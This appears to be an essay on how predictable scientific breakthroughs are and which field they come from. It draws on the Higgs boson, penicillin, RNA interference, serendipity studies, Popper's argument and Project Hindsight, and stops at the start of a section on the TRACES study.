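# How Predictable Scientific Breakthroughs Are, and Which Field a Needed Result Will Come From

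## What a forecast of a breakthrough has to say

Governments, companies and charities pay for research to get particular results, and they have to choose whom to pay before anyone has those results. For example, a health ministry might need a treatment for infections that resist existing antibiotics, and have money for ten research groups. The decisive step might come from microbiologists, who are the obvious candidates, or from chemists, physicists who build microscopes, or computer scientists who model proteins. Each group the ministry funds in one field leaves less money for the others. Researchers in the "science of science", a field that studies research through data on papers, careers and grants, have tried to work out how well anyone can predict where a result will come from.

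For the ministry's purposes, a breakthrough is a result that many later researchers build on, or one that solves a problem long thought out of reach. A forecast of one may address four things: whether the result will come at all (*occurrence*), when it will come (*timing*), the method by which researchers will reach it (*route*), and the field it will come from (*source*). The source is the discipline that developed the decisive idea, method or instrument before anyone applied it to the problem. People often confuse these four. A chemist who tells the ministry that a new class of antibiotics is ten years off has forecast its occurrence and timing but not its route or source, so the ministry still does not know which departments to fund.

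### The Higgs boson

The Higgs boson shows how far apart the four answers can be. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced its detection on 4 July 2012, but the idea came from a problem in the early 1960s with the theory of the weak interaction, the force behind one kind of radioactive decay. The theory worked only if the particles that carry the force had no mass, and physicists knew from experiments that they had some. As *Higgs in a box* (Woithe, Boselli and colleagues, 2022) explains, three teams independently proposed in 1964 that an invisible field fills the universe and that particles get their mass by interacting with it. Only Peter Higgs mentioned that such a field should have a heavy particle of its own, which experimenters could look for.

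How confident a forecaster can be that a breakthrough will occur depends a good deal on how loosely the breakthrough is described. Theorists eventually became almost certain that either the Higgs boson or some substitute for it existed. They could calculate how strongly two W bosons, which carry the weak force, scatter off each other. Without a Higgs boson or a substitute, the result grows with the square of the collision energy until the theory breaks down, so something new had to appear before that point. Wulzer (2015), in *BSM Lessons from the SM Higgs*, calls this kind of argument a "No-Lose Theorem" and puts the limit at about 3 TeV (three trillion electronvolts, a unit of particle energy). CERN's Large Hadron Collider could reach that limit, and physicists relied heavily on the argument when they made the case for building it. Bagger, in *Electroweak Symmetry Breaking at the SSC and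 LHC*, a talk from the early 1990s, called new physics certain but reported in the same passage that there was no direct or indirect evidence for the Higgs boson itself. He then worked through several rival theories that fitted the data equally well.

Theorists also knew much of how to find the Higgs boson early on. In 1975, Ellis, Gaillard and Nanopoulos calculated how it would decay, including into pairs of photons, as they recount in *An Updated Historical Profile of the Higgs Boson* (2015). Photon pairs were one of the signals physicists used to discover it 37 years later. In 1977, physicists first discussed the collider that would produce those pairs.

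Nobody could predict when the Higgs boson would be found, because the theory did not fix its mass, which determines how powerful a machine is needed to make it. The 1975 paper closed with an apology to experimenters "for having no idea what is the mass of the Higgs boson". At LEP, the CERN collider that ran from 1989 to 2000, physicists hoped with each rise in energy that the discovery was close. In LEP's last year they saw a few promising events at a mass of about 115 GeV (billion electronvolts), below the particle's true mass of about 125 GeV. There were too few events to count as a discovery, and CERN shut the machine down to make room for the next one.

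Funding and accidents also affected the date of the discovery, as the chronology in CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* shows. In October 1993 the US government voted to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider, a more powerful American machine already under construction. CERN's council approved its own collider in December 1994. The first protons went round in 2008, but in September of that year a breakdown stopped the machine, and engineers had to remove 53 magnets. To name the year of discovery, a forecaster in 1985 would have had to foresee both the cancellation and the breakdown.

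Physicists could foresee the detection of 2012 because the theory of 1964 already existed, but the field that theory drew on would have been hard to predict. The idea behind the 1964 papers first became prominent in the theory of superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in very cold materials. A photon has no mass in empty space, but inside a superconductor it behaves as if it had some. Philip Anderson, who showed how this happens, conjectured that the same mechanism would work in particle physics. Walter Gilbert argued that relativity ruled it out, and Higgs found a loophole in that argument. One journal turned down an article by Higgs because its editors saw no obvious relevance to physics. A funder in the late 1950s with a question about the weak interaction would have had little reason to pay for work on cold metals, though superconductivity later contributed to both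 the theory and the collider's magnets.

### Two working definitions

The breakthrough in this story dates to either 1964 or 2012, depending on the definition, and counting breakthroughs requires a definition that a computer can apply. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (Maillart, Chataing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two common definitions. Under the combination definition, a breakthrough is the first meaningful joining of ideas that researchers had kept separate. Under the impact definition, it is a result that later work turns out to depend on, which analysts recognise afterwards from heavy citation over many years or from citation patterns that mark a break with earlier work.

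An analyst can see a new combination as soon as the paper appears, but most combinations never become important. Maillart and colleagues find that pairs of concepts drop out of the literature at a high rate, and they expect only some new pairs to matter. The definition also leaves out results that combine nothing new. A 1978 paper already had Higgs bosons and proton collisions in its title, so the 2012 detection of the Higgs boson, which ended the longest particle search in the history of physics, would hardly count as a breakthrough by this definition.

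Impact is closer to what a funder cares about, but it comes late. As Ellis and colleagues recall, particle physicists largely ignored the 1964 papers until 1971, when Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman showed that theories of this type give calculable answers. Someone counting citations in 1970 would have missed one of the main ideas of the century. A forecaster who defines a breakthrough by its impact may have to wait decades for a score.

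### Scoring a forecast

To tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, we need forecasts stated as probabilities and a base rate to compare them with. The base rate is how often events of that kind happen. If one project in five of a certain type succeeds, a person with no special knowledge should give the next one a 20 per cent chance, and a forecaster deserves credit only for improving on that. Breakthroughs have a low base rate, so the share of correct answers is a poor measure of skill. Where one project in a hundred succeeds, a person who always answers "no" is right 99 times in 100 but never identifies a success.

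The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Suppose the ministry pays for five projects, only project A succeeds, and three advisers had given their odds beforehand:

| Adviser | A (succeeds) | B | C | D | E | Brier score | AUC |
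|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 60% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.056 | 1.0 |
| Cara | 6% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.177 | 1.0 |

Ben's score, for instance, is (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) / 5 = 0.056. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

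Ada has simply repeated the base rate. Her calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is perfect on these five projects, since she said one in five and one in five succeeded. She is no use at all for choosing among them. Cara puts the projects in the same order as Ben and so has the same AUC, but her numbers are far too low, and her Brier score is worse than Ada's. A ministry that has already decided to fund one project can safely listen to Cara. If it still has to decide whether any of the five is worth the money, her figures will mislead it. (Five cases are of course far too few to judge anyone's calibration. That takes dozens of forecasts at least, and for rare events many more.)

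Builders of statistical models report AUC more often than any other figure, but a high AUC can make a model look more useful than it is. Maillart and colleagues trained a model to predict which pairs of concepts would appear together in papers one to five years later, and obtained AUCs between 0.954 and 0.967 in four areas of research, including quantum computing and robotics. If only ten of 10,000 possible pairs will form, a model with an AUC in that range might catch nine of them but also flag a tenth of the others, leaving the reader with nine true leads among about a thousand false ones. A true lead here is a link between concepts, and Maillart and colleagues leave it to later research to determine whether the predicted links go on to produce influential work.

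### Hindsight and the missing failures

Few past scientists wrote down probabilities that anyone could score for accuracy, so most of the evidence on how foreseeable discoveries were comes from histories and recollections. This evidence is distorted in two ways.

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. By 2012 the Higgs boson looked like the long-awaited last piece of the Standard Model. Ellis and colleagues recall that in 1975 physicists still regarded the theories behind it as quite hypothetical, and that CERN's early reports on LEP contained no experimental plans to search for it. But they wrote this after their hunch had proved right, so hindsight may have affected their account too. The 1975 text and Bagger's talk are better evidence because their writers did not yet know the outcome.

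Selection on success introduces bias earlier, when the historian picks the cases. How far to trust a confident prediction depends on how many such predictions experts made, including the ones that failed. If they confidently predicted 18 of 20 famous discoveries but made 200 confident predictions in all, their success rate was 9 per cent, not 90. A list of famous discoveries would omit, for example, the failed prediction about supersymmetry, a theory that gives each known particle a partner. Theorists widely expected evidence for it to appear along with the Higgs boson, but by April 2015 the collider had found none. Selection distorts judgements about source in the same way. The idea that particle physics borrowed from superconductivity is famous because it worked, and nobody has kept a list of the analogies between the two fields that failed. *Towards an explanatory and computational theory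 of scientific discovery* (2009) notes that most scientific inquiry follows paths that lead to no Nobel Prize, and suggests open laboratory notebooks as a source of data on them.

### Expected and unexpected discoveries

Both distortions bear on the best-known attempt to say which discoveries can be foreseen. *Data-driven predictions in the science of science* (Clauset, Larremore and Sinatra, 2017), an essay in *Science*, places seventeen major discoveries on a line from unexpected to expected. Gravitational waves, the structure of DNA, the human genome sequence and the Higgs boson are towards the expected end. CRISPR gene editing, the cosmic microwave background (radiation left over from the early universe) and penicillin, whose importance went unrecognised for fifteen years, are towards the unexpected end. *Prediction and it limits for scientific discovery* (Clauset, 2021), a talk built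 around the same figure, describes each kind. An expected discovery follows a build-up of theory and evidence and fits with other ideas. An unexpected one changes how people understand the world or proves useful somewhere else. "Normal" discoveries fall between the two, partly fitting existing ideas and partly surprising people.

The line is an illustration that the three scientists drew without measuring anything, and they drew it in 2017, when all seventeen results were already known. A single line also can't show four separate answers. The Higgs boson belongs at the expected end for occurrence and route, but would be much further from it for timing. Surprise also varies from person to person. In *Advancing science by designing for surprise*, Evans, Petroff and King (2026) imagine two dissertations with identical findings, one written for readers who already share the intuitions behind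 it and the other for readers who hold different suppositions and so are open to surprise. Anderson, who came to the Higgs mechanism from superconductors, found it plausible before most particle physicists did.

Clauset, Larremore and Sinatra thought one could predict mostly averages from data. The distribution of citations is regular, with a handful of papers collecting thousands and most collecting few or none. Scientists with many citations go on to get more, but Sinatra, in Northeastern University's *Predicting discoveries*, attributes this to a loop of visibility, luck and positive response, which makes it weak evidence of who will discover something next. She adds that a scientist's major work comes at a random point in their career. In his talk, Clauset illustrates how individuals differ from the average with a study he did with Way, Morgan and Larremore. Among 2,453 computer science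 professors, average output climbs for about five years after hiring, then declines slowly and levels off, much as fifty years of earlier studies had found. But when the team fitted a curve to each of the 1,091 professors with ten to twenty-five years on the job, only about one in five followed that pattern.

The three researchers were much more doubtful about predicting single discoveries. Citations reflect past interest, and some papers get little attention for decades before anyone needs them. CU Boulder's *The possibilities and limits of using data to predict scientific discoveries* gives the example of a 1935 paper by Einstein on quantum mechanics, which was only modestly cited for several decades and is now among the most important in its subject. The three hoped for better data, including preprints, conference talks and rejected grant proposals. Rejected proposals would be especially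 useful because they would supply some of the failures missing from the data. Meanwhile, they advised funders to hedge by supporting many kinds of scientists and approaches. Clauset went further when he spoke to Collins for *Science Funding Prioritizes Past Success—and That's a Problem*, proposing that funders discard the proposals that fall short of basic requirements and choose among the rest at random.

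That advice is for someone choosing between proposals already submitted, but the ministry must first decide which departments to invite. The essay's list of things to predict (what, by whom, when and where) does not quite include the discipline an idea will come from, and figures on careers and citation counts are little help in predicting it. Clauset came closest to addressing this when he took the dormant papers as a sign that researchers needed to "zoom out even farther" and study how fields and subfields interact.

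## Whether future knowledge can be foreseen at all

Some philosophers think nobody can predict new knowledge by any method, in which case better data on fields would not help the health ministry. The best-known version of this argument is Karl Popper's, in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper was attacking "historicism", his word for the belief that history follows laws people can use to predict what happens next. He had Marxism chiefly in mind, but if he was right, research planners cannot predict new knowledge either.

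### Popper's argument

The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes the five steps of the argument, which run roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
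4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Therefore historicists are attempting something impossible.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper thought this step convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". As the blogger puts it, someone in 1957 with a clear idea of the internet and how it worked would have made the internet part of the knowledge of 1957.

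Popper admitted that this fell short of a proof, but said he had one, which he published in 1982. The proof is that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine predicting its own next result has to do all the work of producing that result, so it can't have the prediction before the result. But the ministry only wants to know which of ten laboratories will succeed, and it doesn't need the details of what they will find. Popper himself accepted that economists, for example, could predict what would happen under stated conditions, and he ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it.

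Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 of Popper's argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody has any of it now. A professor could just as truthfully tell students that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but this wouldn't show that the exam contained any such questions. The article accepts from experience that the future will bring plenty of surprises, and denies only that Popper proved this by logic. It also mentions a simpler reply that is more useful to a funder, which is that some people early in the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

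### MacIntyre and the wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre built on an example of Popper's. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub. By describing the wheel, the forecaster has already invented it, so nobody can invent it later. MacIntyre concluded that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is incoherent.

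MacIntyre's argument depends heavily on the word "radically". People imagined flying machines centuries before anyone built one, but MacIntyre replied that anybody who knew about birds and machines could combine the two ideas without needing a new one. His argument also covers only predictions made on rational grounds, so a lucky prophecy would not refute it.

By this standard, much of what funders want is not radically new. A drug that kills resistant bacteria is a combination of familiar ideas, like a flying machine, and the ministry can describe it well enough to recognise it, even though it can't describe the molecule. Even with the wheel, the argument rules out stating the content of the discovery and any route that depends on the missing concept, but little else. Someone who dragged logs and had no idea of a wheel could still have forecast that an easier way would be found within a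 few generations, probably by woodworkers rather than flint-knappers.

A forecast of which field a result will come from fails in the same way when the field itself is a new concept. In *Revolutionary Science*, Casadevall and Fang (2016) list 25 scientific revolutions, each of which, by their definition, launched a new field. X-ray crystallography was one of the fields that followed the discovery of X-rays in 1895, and it later produced images used to develop the double-helix model of DNA. Nobody in 1890 could have named it as the field to fund. A forecaster who divides probability among existing disciplines should therefore reserve some for disciplines that don't exist yet.

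MacIntyre also had a weaker argument from mathematics. In 1936 the logician Alonzo Church showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no computer could ever pick out the formulas that mathematicians would prove in the next ten years. But Church's theorem covers proofs of any length, and people can write proofs only up to some maximum length in ten years. A computer could in principle generate and check every proof that short, though it would take far too long to be practical. A forecaster who deals in probabilities also doesn't need an infallible procedure. MacIntyre's own example counts against him too. He held that nobody could rationally have predicted Alan Turing's theorem of 1936, on which much of computing rests. But David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed the question in 1928, and Church and Turing answered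 it independently within months of each other.

MacIntyre also pointed to choices people have yet to make, rivals who try to outguess one another, and accidents. These are real obstacles to prediction, but they mostly affect when a discovery happens, as when Congress cancelled the American collider that might have found the Higgs boson first. None of this settles whether forecasters can name the source of a result, which has to be judged from how past discoveries happened.

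### Lucky discoveries

The obvious evidence against foresight is serendipity, which means finding something valuable without looking for it, or finding what one was looking for by an unplanned route. In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2018) distinguishes four types by whether the researchers had a particular problem in mind and which problem they solved, starting from examples in the papers of the sociologist Robert Merton.

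In Walpolian serendipity, researchers working on one problem solve another. In 1897 Eduard Buchner wanted to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation, and discovered that yeast extract with no living cells could still turn sugar into alcohol. In Mertonian serendipity, researchers solve the problem they set out to solve, but by an unexpected route. Charles Goodyear had spent about a decade trying to make rubber withstand heat when he found a way by accidentally letting a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove.

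The other two types start without a definite problem. In Bushian serendipity, the discovery meets a need that already exists. Constantin Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar in 1879 when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which came from saccharin. In Stephanian serendipity, the need comes later. In 1903 Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask and saw that it cracked but held together, because a film of dried cellulose nitrate had stuck to the inside. According to Pievani's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, he put the flask away in a cupboard until cars created a demand for safety glass.

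The difference matters to a funder. Anyone who wanted better rubber in 1837 would have paid people who were experimenting on rubber, so Goodyear's accidental discovery came from the expected source, though by an unexpected route. Buchner is a harder case because his discovery about fermentation came from work on immunisation, which someone interested in fermentation would have had little reason to fund. Yaqub therefore denies that serendipity always favours basic research over targeted research. He also warns that the types are not clearly separate, since a sugar import company supported Fahlberg's supposedly open-ended programme.

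Merton's examples are better as illustrations than as history, because he required only that they be plausible. One traces modern chemotherapy to the investigation of a 1943 explosion that exposed soldiers to mustard gas, but doctors at Yale had already treated a cancer patient with a related compound in 1942. Merton wrote himself reminders to check such stories but mostly didn't.

### Penicillin

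Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, had been interested in substances that kill bacteria for years before he discovered penicillin. In the early 1920s he found one, lysozyme, in tears and nasal mucus. He also liked to play with his cultures. According to Yaqub, he streaked plates with bacteria of different colours that grew into pictures, including a Union Jack. The usual short account of the discovery, which the Swiss magazine Horizons repeats, is that he mislaid a petri dish.

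In the summer of 1928 Fleming went on holiday, leaving a pile of plates of staphylococci, bacteria that infect wounds, on his bench. In September he found mould on one of them, and the bacteria around it had dissolved. The spore had probably drifted up from a laboratory downstairs where a colleague kept moulds. Penicillin, which the mould produced, does little to colonies that have already grown, so the mould needed a head start, and a cool spell at the beginning of the holiday may have given it one.

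Fleming grew more of the mould and showed that the fluid around it killed many dangerous bacteria without harming white blood cells. In his 1929 paper he recommended the fluid mainly as a laboratory aid for isolating the influenza bacillus, though he also suggested it might work as an antiseptic. His assistants could not purify the active substance because it kept breaking down, and he moved on to other work.

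Oxford researchers turned penicillin into a drug about a decade after Fleming discovered it. Ernst Chain, a biochemist working with the pathologist Howard Florey, came across Fleming's paper in about 1938 while reading about substances that microbes make against each other. Their colleague Norman Heatley worked out how to extract penicillin without destroying it. On 25 May 1940 the team gave eight mice a lethal dose of streptococci and treated four of them. By the next morning only the treated mice were alive. In 1941 the team treated a policeman, Albert Alexander, who began to recover but died when the penicillin ran out. To make enough of it, they needed help from American fermentation specialists, who grew the mould in deep tanks on a by-product of corn processing and found a more productive strain on a rotting melon.

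A forecaster in 1925 could not have foreseen the spore, the holiday, the weather or the date. A mould would not have been an absurd guess, since a French medical student, Ernest Duchesne, had reported in 1897 that a *Penicillium* mould could protect animals from infection, but almost nobody had noticed. The fields were easier to predict. A funder who wanted a drug against bacteria would have turned to bacteriologists and chemists, and people from those fields took most of the decisive steps, though the part played by fermentation specialists would have been a surprise.

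### How common luck is

Famous stories like Fleming's are little evidence of how often luck matters. Juan Miguel Campanario tried to measure this in 1996, using short commentaries in which scientists looked back on their own highly cited papers. *Measuring impact in research evaluations* (Bornmann, 2014) reports that 17 of the 205 commentaries, or 8.3 per cent, mentioned some kind of serendipity. Alexander Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026), a study of more than 750 major discoveries, found reports of a serendipitous moment in about one in six.

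With samples of these sizes, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 8 and 17 per cent. The gap may arise because Krauss's discoveries were famous, whereas Campanario's papers were only much cited, and people tell more stories about famous discoveries. Both figures also depend on what scientists chose to mention, and someone writing a few paragraphs about an old paper might leave out a lucky accident or play it up because it makes a good story. A scientist who found what they were looking for may still have surprised people in other fields. We therefore can't work out from these figures what share of discoveries an outside forecaster would have missed.

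### Discoveries made more than once

Two or more people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which would be rare if discoveries depended mainly on unrepeatable accidents. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), listed 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by more than one person. They argued that inventions grow out of existing knowledge, so once the parts are available, somebody is likely to put them together. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, gives similar examples: five inventors of the electric telegraph, four of photography, and two scientists who separately predicted the planet Neptune in 1846.

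The telegraph shows how this kind of evidence can help predict which field a result will come from. A funder would have had trouble picking the inventors, since Samuel Morse was a painter and Charles Wheatstone a physicist. But their telegraphs depended on electromagnetism, which grew out of Hans Christian Ørsted's discovery in 1820 that an electric current moves a compass needle. Someone in 1830 had a fair chance of predicting which field would provide a way to send messages along a wire.

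Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because the rivals gave up when they heard the news. Casadevall and Fang think someone else would certainly have discovered the double helix if James Watson and Francis Crick had not. Several scientists were working on DNA with similar techniques, and Linus Pauling published an incorrect three-stranded model before Watson and Crick published theirs. But luck helped decide who was first, because Watson happened to share an office with a chemist, Jerry Donohue, who noticed that Watson was using the wrong structures for the bases.

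Merton's claim is hard to test because, for any discovery made only once, he could say that someone else would have made it later. Pievani points out that nobody can rerun history to check, and that hindsight easily makes a string of coincidences look inevitable. The number of multiple discoveries also depends on how similar two discoveries must be to count as the same one. Yaqub cites Susan Cozzens's suggestion that multiples may partly be a by-product of how scientists settle priority disputes.

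Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance alone can produce many multiples. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one at random. On average one hand lands on each apple, and the probability that exactly *k* hands land on a given apple is about 1/(*e* × *k*!), where *e* is 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. Price compared the result with 264 multiples that Merton and Elinor Barber had studied:

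| Discoverers (or hands on an apple) | Merton and Barber's multiples | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |

The match is close, although it relies on a convenient choice of 1,000 apples. The same calculation leaves about 368 of them unpicked, so multiples do not show that any particular discovery was inevitable. Multiples are expected when many people search the same area, and a forecaster who sees many people searching there can reasonably expect some discoveries.

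### What a new instrument could have told a forecaster

Krauss found that discoveries with a reputation for luck usually came shortly after somebody created a powerful new tool. *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), a blog post, describes his sample as including all 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2022, along with others from textbooks and "top 100" lists. An improved microscope revealed cells, for example, and a discharge tube (a glass tube that carries current through thin gas) revealed X-rays. Other researchers with the same tool could have found the same thing. Krauss concludes that new methods help to predict discoveries, including those called serendipitous.

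Krauss may well be right about how discoveries happened, but that account started from successes and looked back for the tools behind them. A funder needs to know whether a new tool will lead to a discovery. Suppose that each of 750 great discoveries followed a different new instrument or method, and that scientists introduced 15,000 such tools over the same period. A new tool would then have had a 5 per cent chance of leading to a great discovery, even though every great discovery had a new tool behind it. The funder would also need to know how often ordinary papers rely on new tools. If they do so nearly as often as great discoveries, the use of a new tool hardly helps to predict which work will be great.

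Three of Krauss's own examples suggest how much a forecaster could have predicted from the instrument. Physicists had been using the same kind of discharge tube for about twenty years when Wilhelm Röntgen noticed X-rays in 1895. A forecaster might have guessed that the tubes would lead to more discoveries, but not when, and certainly not that doctors would benefit.

In the 1960s, Baruch Blumberg was looking for inherited differences between people's blood proteins when he found one that turned out to belong to the hepatitis B virus. He used gel diffusion, a technique that shows blood proteins as lines in a jelly and was by then well over a decade old. A forecaster could have predicted that the technique would reveal unknown proteins, but a ministry worried about hepatitis would have had little reason to fund research on inheritance.

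The discovery of the first planet around a Sun-like star best supports Krauss's view. In 1952 the astronomer Otto Struve proposed looking for planets by measuring how they make their stars wobble. He calculated that a planet like Jupiter in a very tight orbit would shift its star's speed by about 200 metres per second, and saw no reason why such planets should not exist. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz used a new, more precise spectrograph to find one in a four-day orbit. Most astronomers had not expected a giant planet so close to its star, but Struve had identified the method and the source of the discovery 43 years earlier because he had a theory of what a better instrument would show.

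The discoverers did not know about some other forecasts of this kind. Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky predicted neutron stars some three decades before anyone observed a pulsar, which is a type of neutron star. George Gamow predicted the cosmic microwave background about two decades before it was detected. Yaqub counts both discoveries as serendipitous because the observers were unaware of the predictions, and contrasts them with the Higgs boson, which physicists were looking for. Clauset and colleagues put the microwave background towards the unexpected end of their line. It did surprise Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, the radio astronomers at Bell Labs who detected it, but a forecaster who had read Gamow could have expected it.

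Instruments may be more useful for ruling discoveries out. Krauss argues in a book on the same data that the odds of a serendipitous breakthrough are zero until the necessary tools exist. For example, biologists use PCR to copy small stretches of DNA. Casadevall and Fang note that the basic concept was in print more than a decade before Kary Mullis made it famous, but the method needed a heat-resistant enzyme, which came from a microbe that lives in hot conditions. A forecaster who knew that this enzyme was missing could have said that the method would not work well yet, and that microbiologists who study such organisms might supply the enzyme.

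### RNA interference

Research tools and independent discoveries of the same thing offer some evidence of what people will find and roughly when. But funders usually pick people, and researchers have many theories about who makes breakthroughs. Chai (2013), in *Moving Beyond Bibliometrics*, tested many of these theories together on RNA interference, a process in which double-stranded RNA causes cells to switch off a matching gene.

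Several groups observed RNA interference before anyone explained it. Around 1990, plant biologists gave petunias an extra pigment gene to make them darker, but got flowers that were partly or wholly white. Researchers reported a similar effect in a bread mould in 1992 and called it "quelling". In 1995, Su Guo and Kenneth Kemphues switched off a gene in worms with antisense RNA, a strand that pairs with the gene's messenger RNA. The opposite strand, which they had included as a control and which should have had no effect, worked equally well. Plant virologists observed the effect again in 1997. In 1998, Andrew Fire and Craig Mello worked out that the trigger was double-stranded RNA, which had contaminated the earlier single-stranded preparations. They won a Nobel Prize for this discovery in 2006.

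Chai collected 1,551 papers on related topics, by 3,959 authors, and used the authors' records before 1998 to predict how they would do that year. The theories were about factors such as whether a scientist was a specialist or a generalist, young or experienced, central to the community or on its edge, and at a prestigious institution or not. The table shows the share of the variation between scientists that the regressions explained.

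| Outcome in 1998 | Career theories alone | With past papers and citations added |
|---|---|---|
| Being an author of the Nobel-winning paper | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Having a paper in the top tenth by citations | 5.3% | 20% |
| Number of citations | 13.1% | 37.8% |
| Number of papers | 13.4% | 49.6% |

Past output predicts future output fairly well, but almost nothing seems to predict the breakthrough. The top row looks worse than it is, because only six of the 3,959 scientists wrote the Nobel paper, and even a useful forecast of so rare an outcome explains little of the variation. A shortlist of 400 names that included all six would explain only about 1.4 per cent, and one of about 800 names would explain 0.6 per cent. But Chai fitted the regressions to the same scientists whose results they were supposed to explain, which usually makes a model look better than it is. The theories might narrow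 the list of candidates somewhat, but nobody could use them to pick the winners.

To find out why so many people had missed the discovery, Chai interviewed 18 scientists, chosen mainly because the model had been badly wrong about them. Many had treated the effect as a handy way to switch off genes. One of the two who made the 1995 observation recalled that once they knew it acted on a specific gene, "we didn't really care how it worked". Others were put off by the accepted theory that double-stranded RNA was inert. The interviewees were looking back after a Nobel Prize, so they may have remembered events as tidier than they were, but Chai checked their accounts against published papers and Nobel lectures.

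The citations support another of Chai's explanations, that the communities did not talk to each other. Plant and fungus researchers cited one another, and worm researchers cited other worm researchers, but neither group cited the other. An animal virologist said that the plant sessions at virology meetings "might as well be lectured in Latin". Fire and Mello, however, cited the plant work in their paper. A plant biologist told Chai that the role of double-stranded RNA had amazed animal researchers but was "completely expected" in plants. A plant group published a similar finding the same year as Fire and Mello's paper.

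Chai defined the community in 2011, using search terms taken partly from the Nobel lectures, and so could include the work on petunias, moulds and worms in one sample. A funder in 1995 would first have had to realise that all three concerned the same problem.

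## Tracing inventions back to the research behind them

Chai started from one discovery and worked back to the people who had come close to making it. In the 1960s and 1970s, US government agencies and medical researchers did something similar for dozens of inventions, hoping to learn which kinds of research deserved money. They followed roughly the same steps:

1. Choose some finished inventions, such as missiles or medical treatments.
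2. List the earlier pieces of research, or "events", that each invention depended on, by reading papers and asking the people involved.
3. Classify each event by its date, the aim of the people who did the work, and their discipline.
4. Count the events in each class.

The investigators mainly wanted to compare directed research, which people do to meet a stated practical need, with undirected research, which they do without one. If nearly everything useful comes from directed research, the health ministry can limit its funding to people who already work on infections. But if most of it comes from undirected research, the ministry may depend on people in other fields who have never thought about infections. Three well-known studies gave very different answers about how much each kind of research contributes.

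### Project Hindsight

The US Department of Defense set up Project Hindsight in the mid-1960s to find out what it had gained from about $10 billion of spending on science and technology since 1945. *Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967) summarised the results in *Science*, and *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) gives the full account.

Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They compared each one with an older system that did a similar job to find what was new. Then they asked the designers where each new idea had come from, went to the person or document the designers named, and repeated the question until they reached the originator. They counted the appearance of a new idea, together with the work that first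 tested it, as one event. The teams had about three months for each system and documented 710 events, which they estimated was between a third and a half of what a more thorough search would have found.

They traced technology back only to about 1945 or, if the older system had used a cruder version of it, to the time when engineers developed that system. They accepted some scientific work from as early as 1935. They counted research as directed if it began with a stated problem and ended with a report to whoever had posed it, and as undirected if it began with an observation and ended with a report to other scientists.

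By these rules, 91 per cent of the events were technology and 9 per cent were science. Sherwin and Isenson reported that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95 per cent of the events, and that only 0.3 per cent, or about two of the 710, came from undirected science.

The teams also compared results with spending, an advantage over most tracings. Industry and other federal agencies had spent about $6 billion on research over the same period. If every dollar had been equally useful to the military, nearly 40 per cent of the events would have come from that money, but only about 5 per cent did. This is some evidence that people with a need get more from research they pay for themselves, although we would expect weapons to draw mostly on military research anyway.

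The figure of 0.3 per cent leaves out most of the science the engineers used. They relied on Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, which they had learned at university and were far too old to count. Fewer than 16 per cent of the technology events depended on science done after about 1935. Sherwin and Isenson said their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more, because it mostly reaches engineers through established theories, textbooks and handbooks. The final report adds that people who wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier would hardly have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics, the quantum theory of how electrons behave.

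Another problem is that the study weights every advance equally, so the transistor counts for no more than a better way to weld aluminium. The final report defends this by arguing that a transistor would have been useless in a missile's computer if the other components had remained bulky and unreliable. This shows that the missile needed all its parts, but a funder also wants to know which ones would have been hard to get. A philosopher at the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds much of the country's undirected research, made equal weighting one of his main objections to the study.

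### TRACES

In 1966, after foundation officials and others had expressed concern about a draft of the Hindsight report, the Defense Department removed a sentence that called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small". The foundation also commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually known as TRACES.

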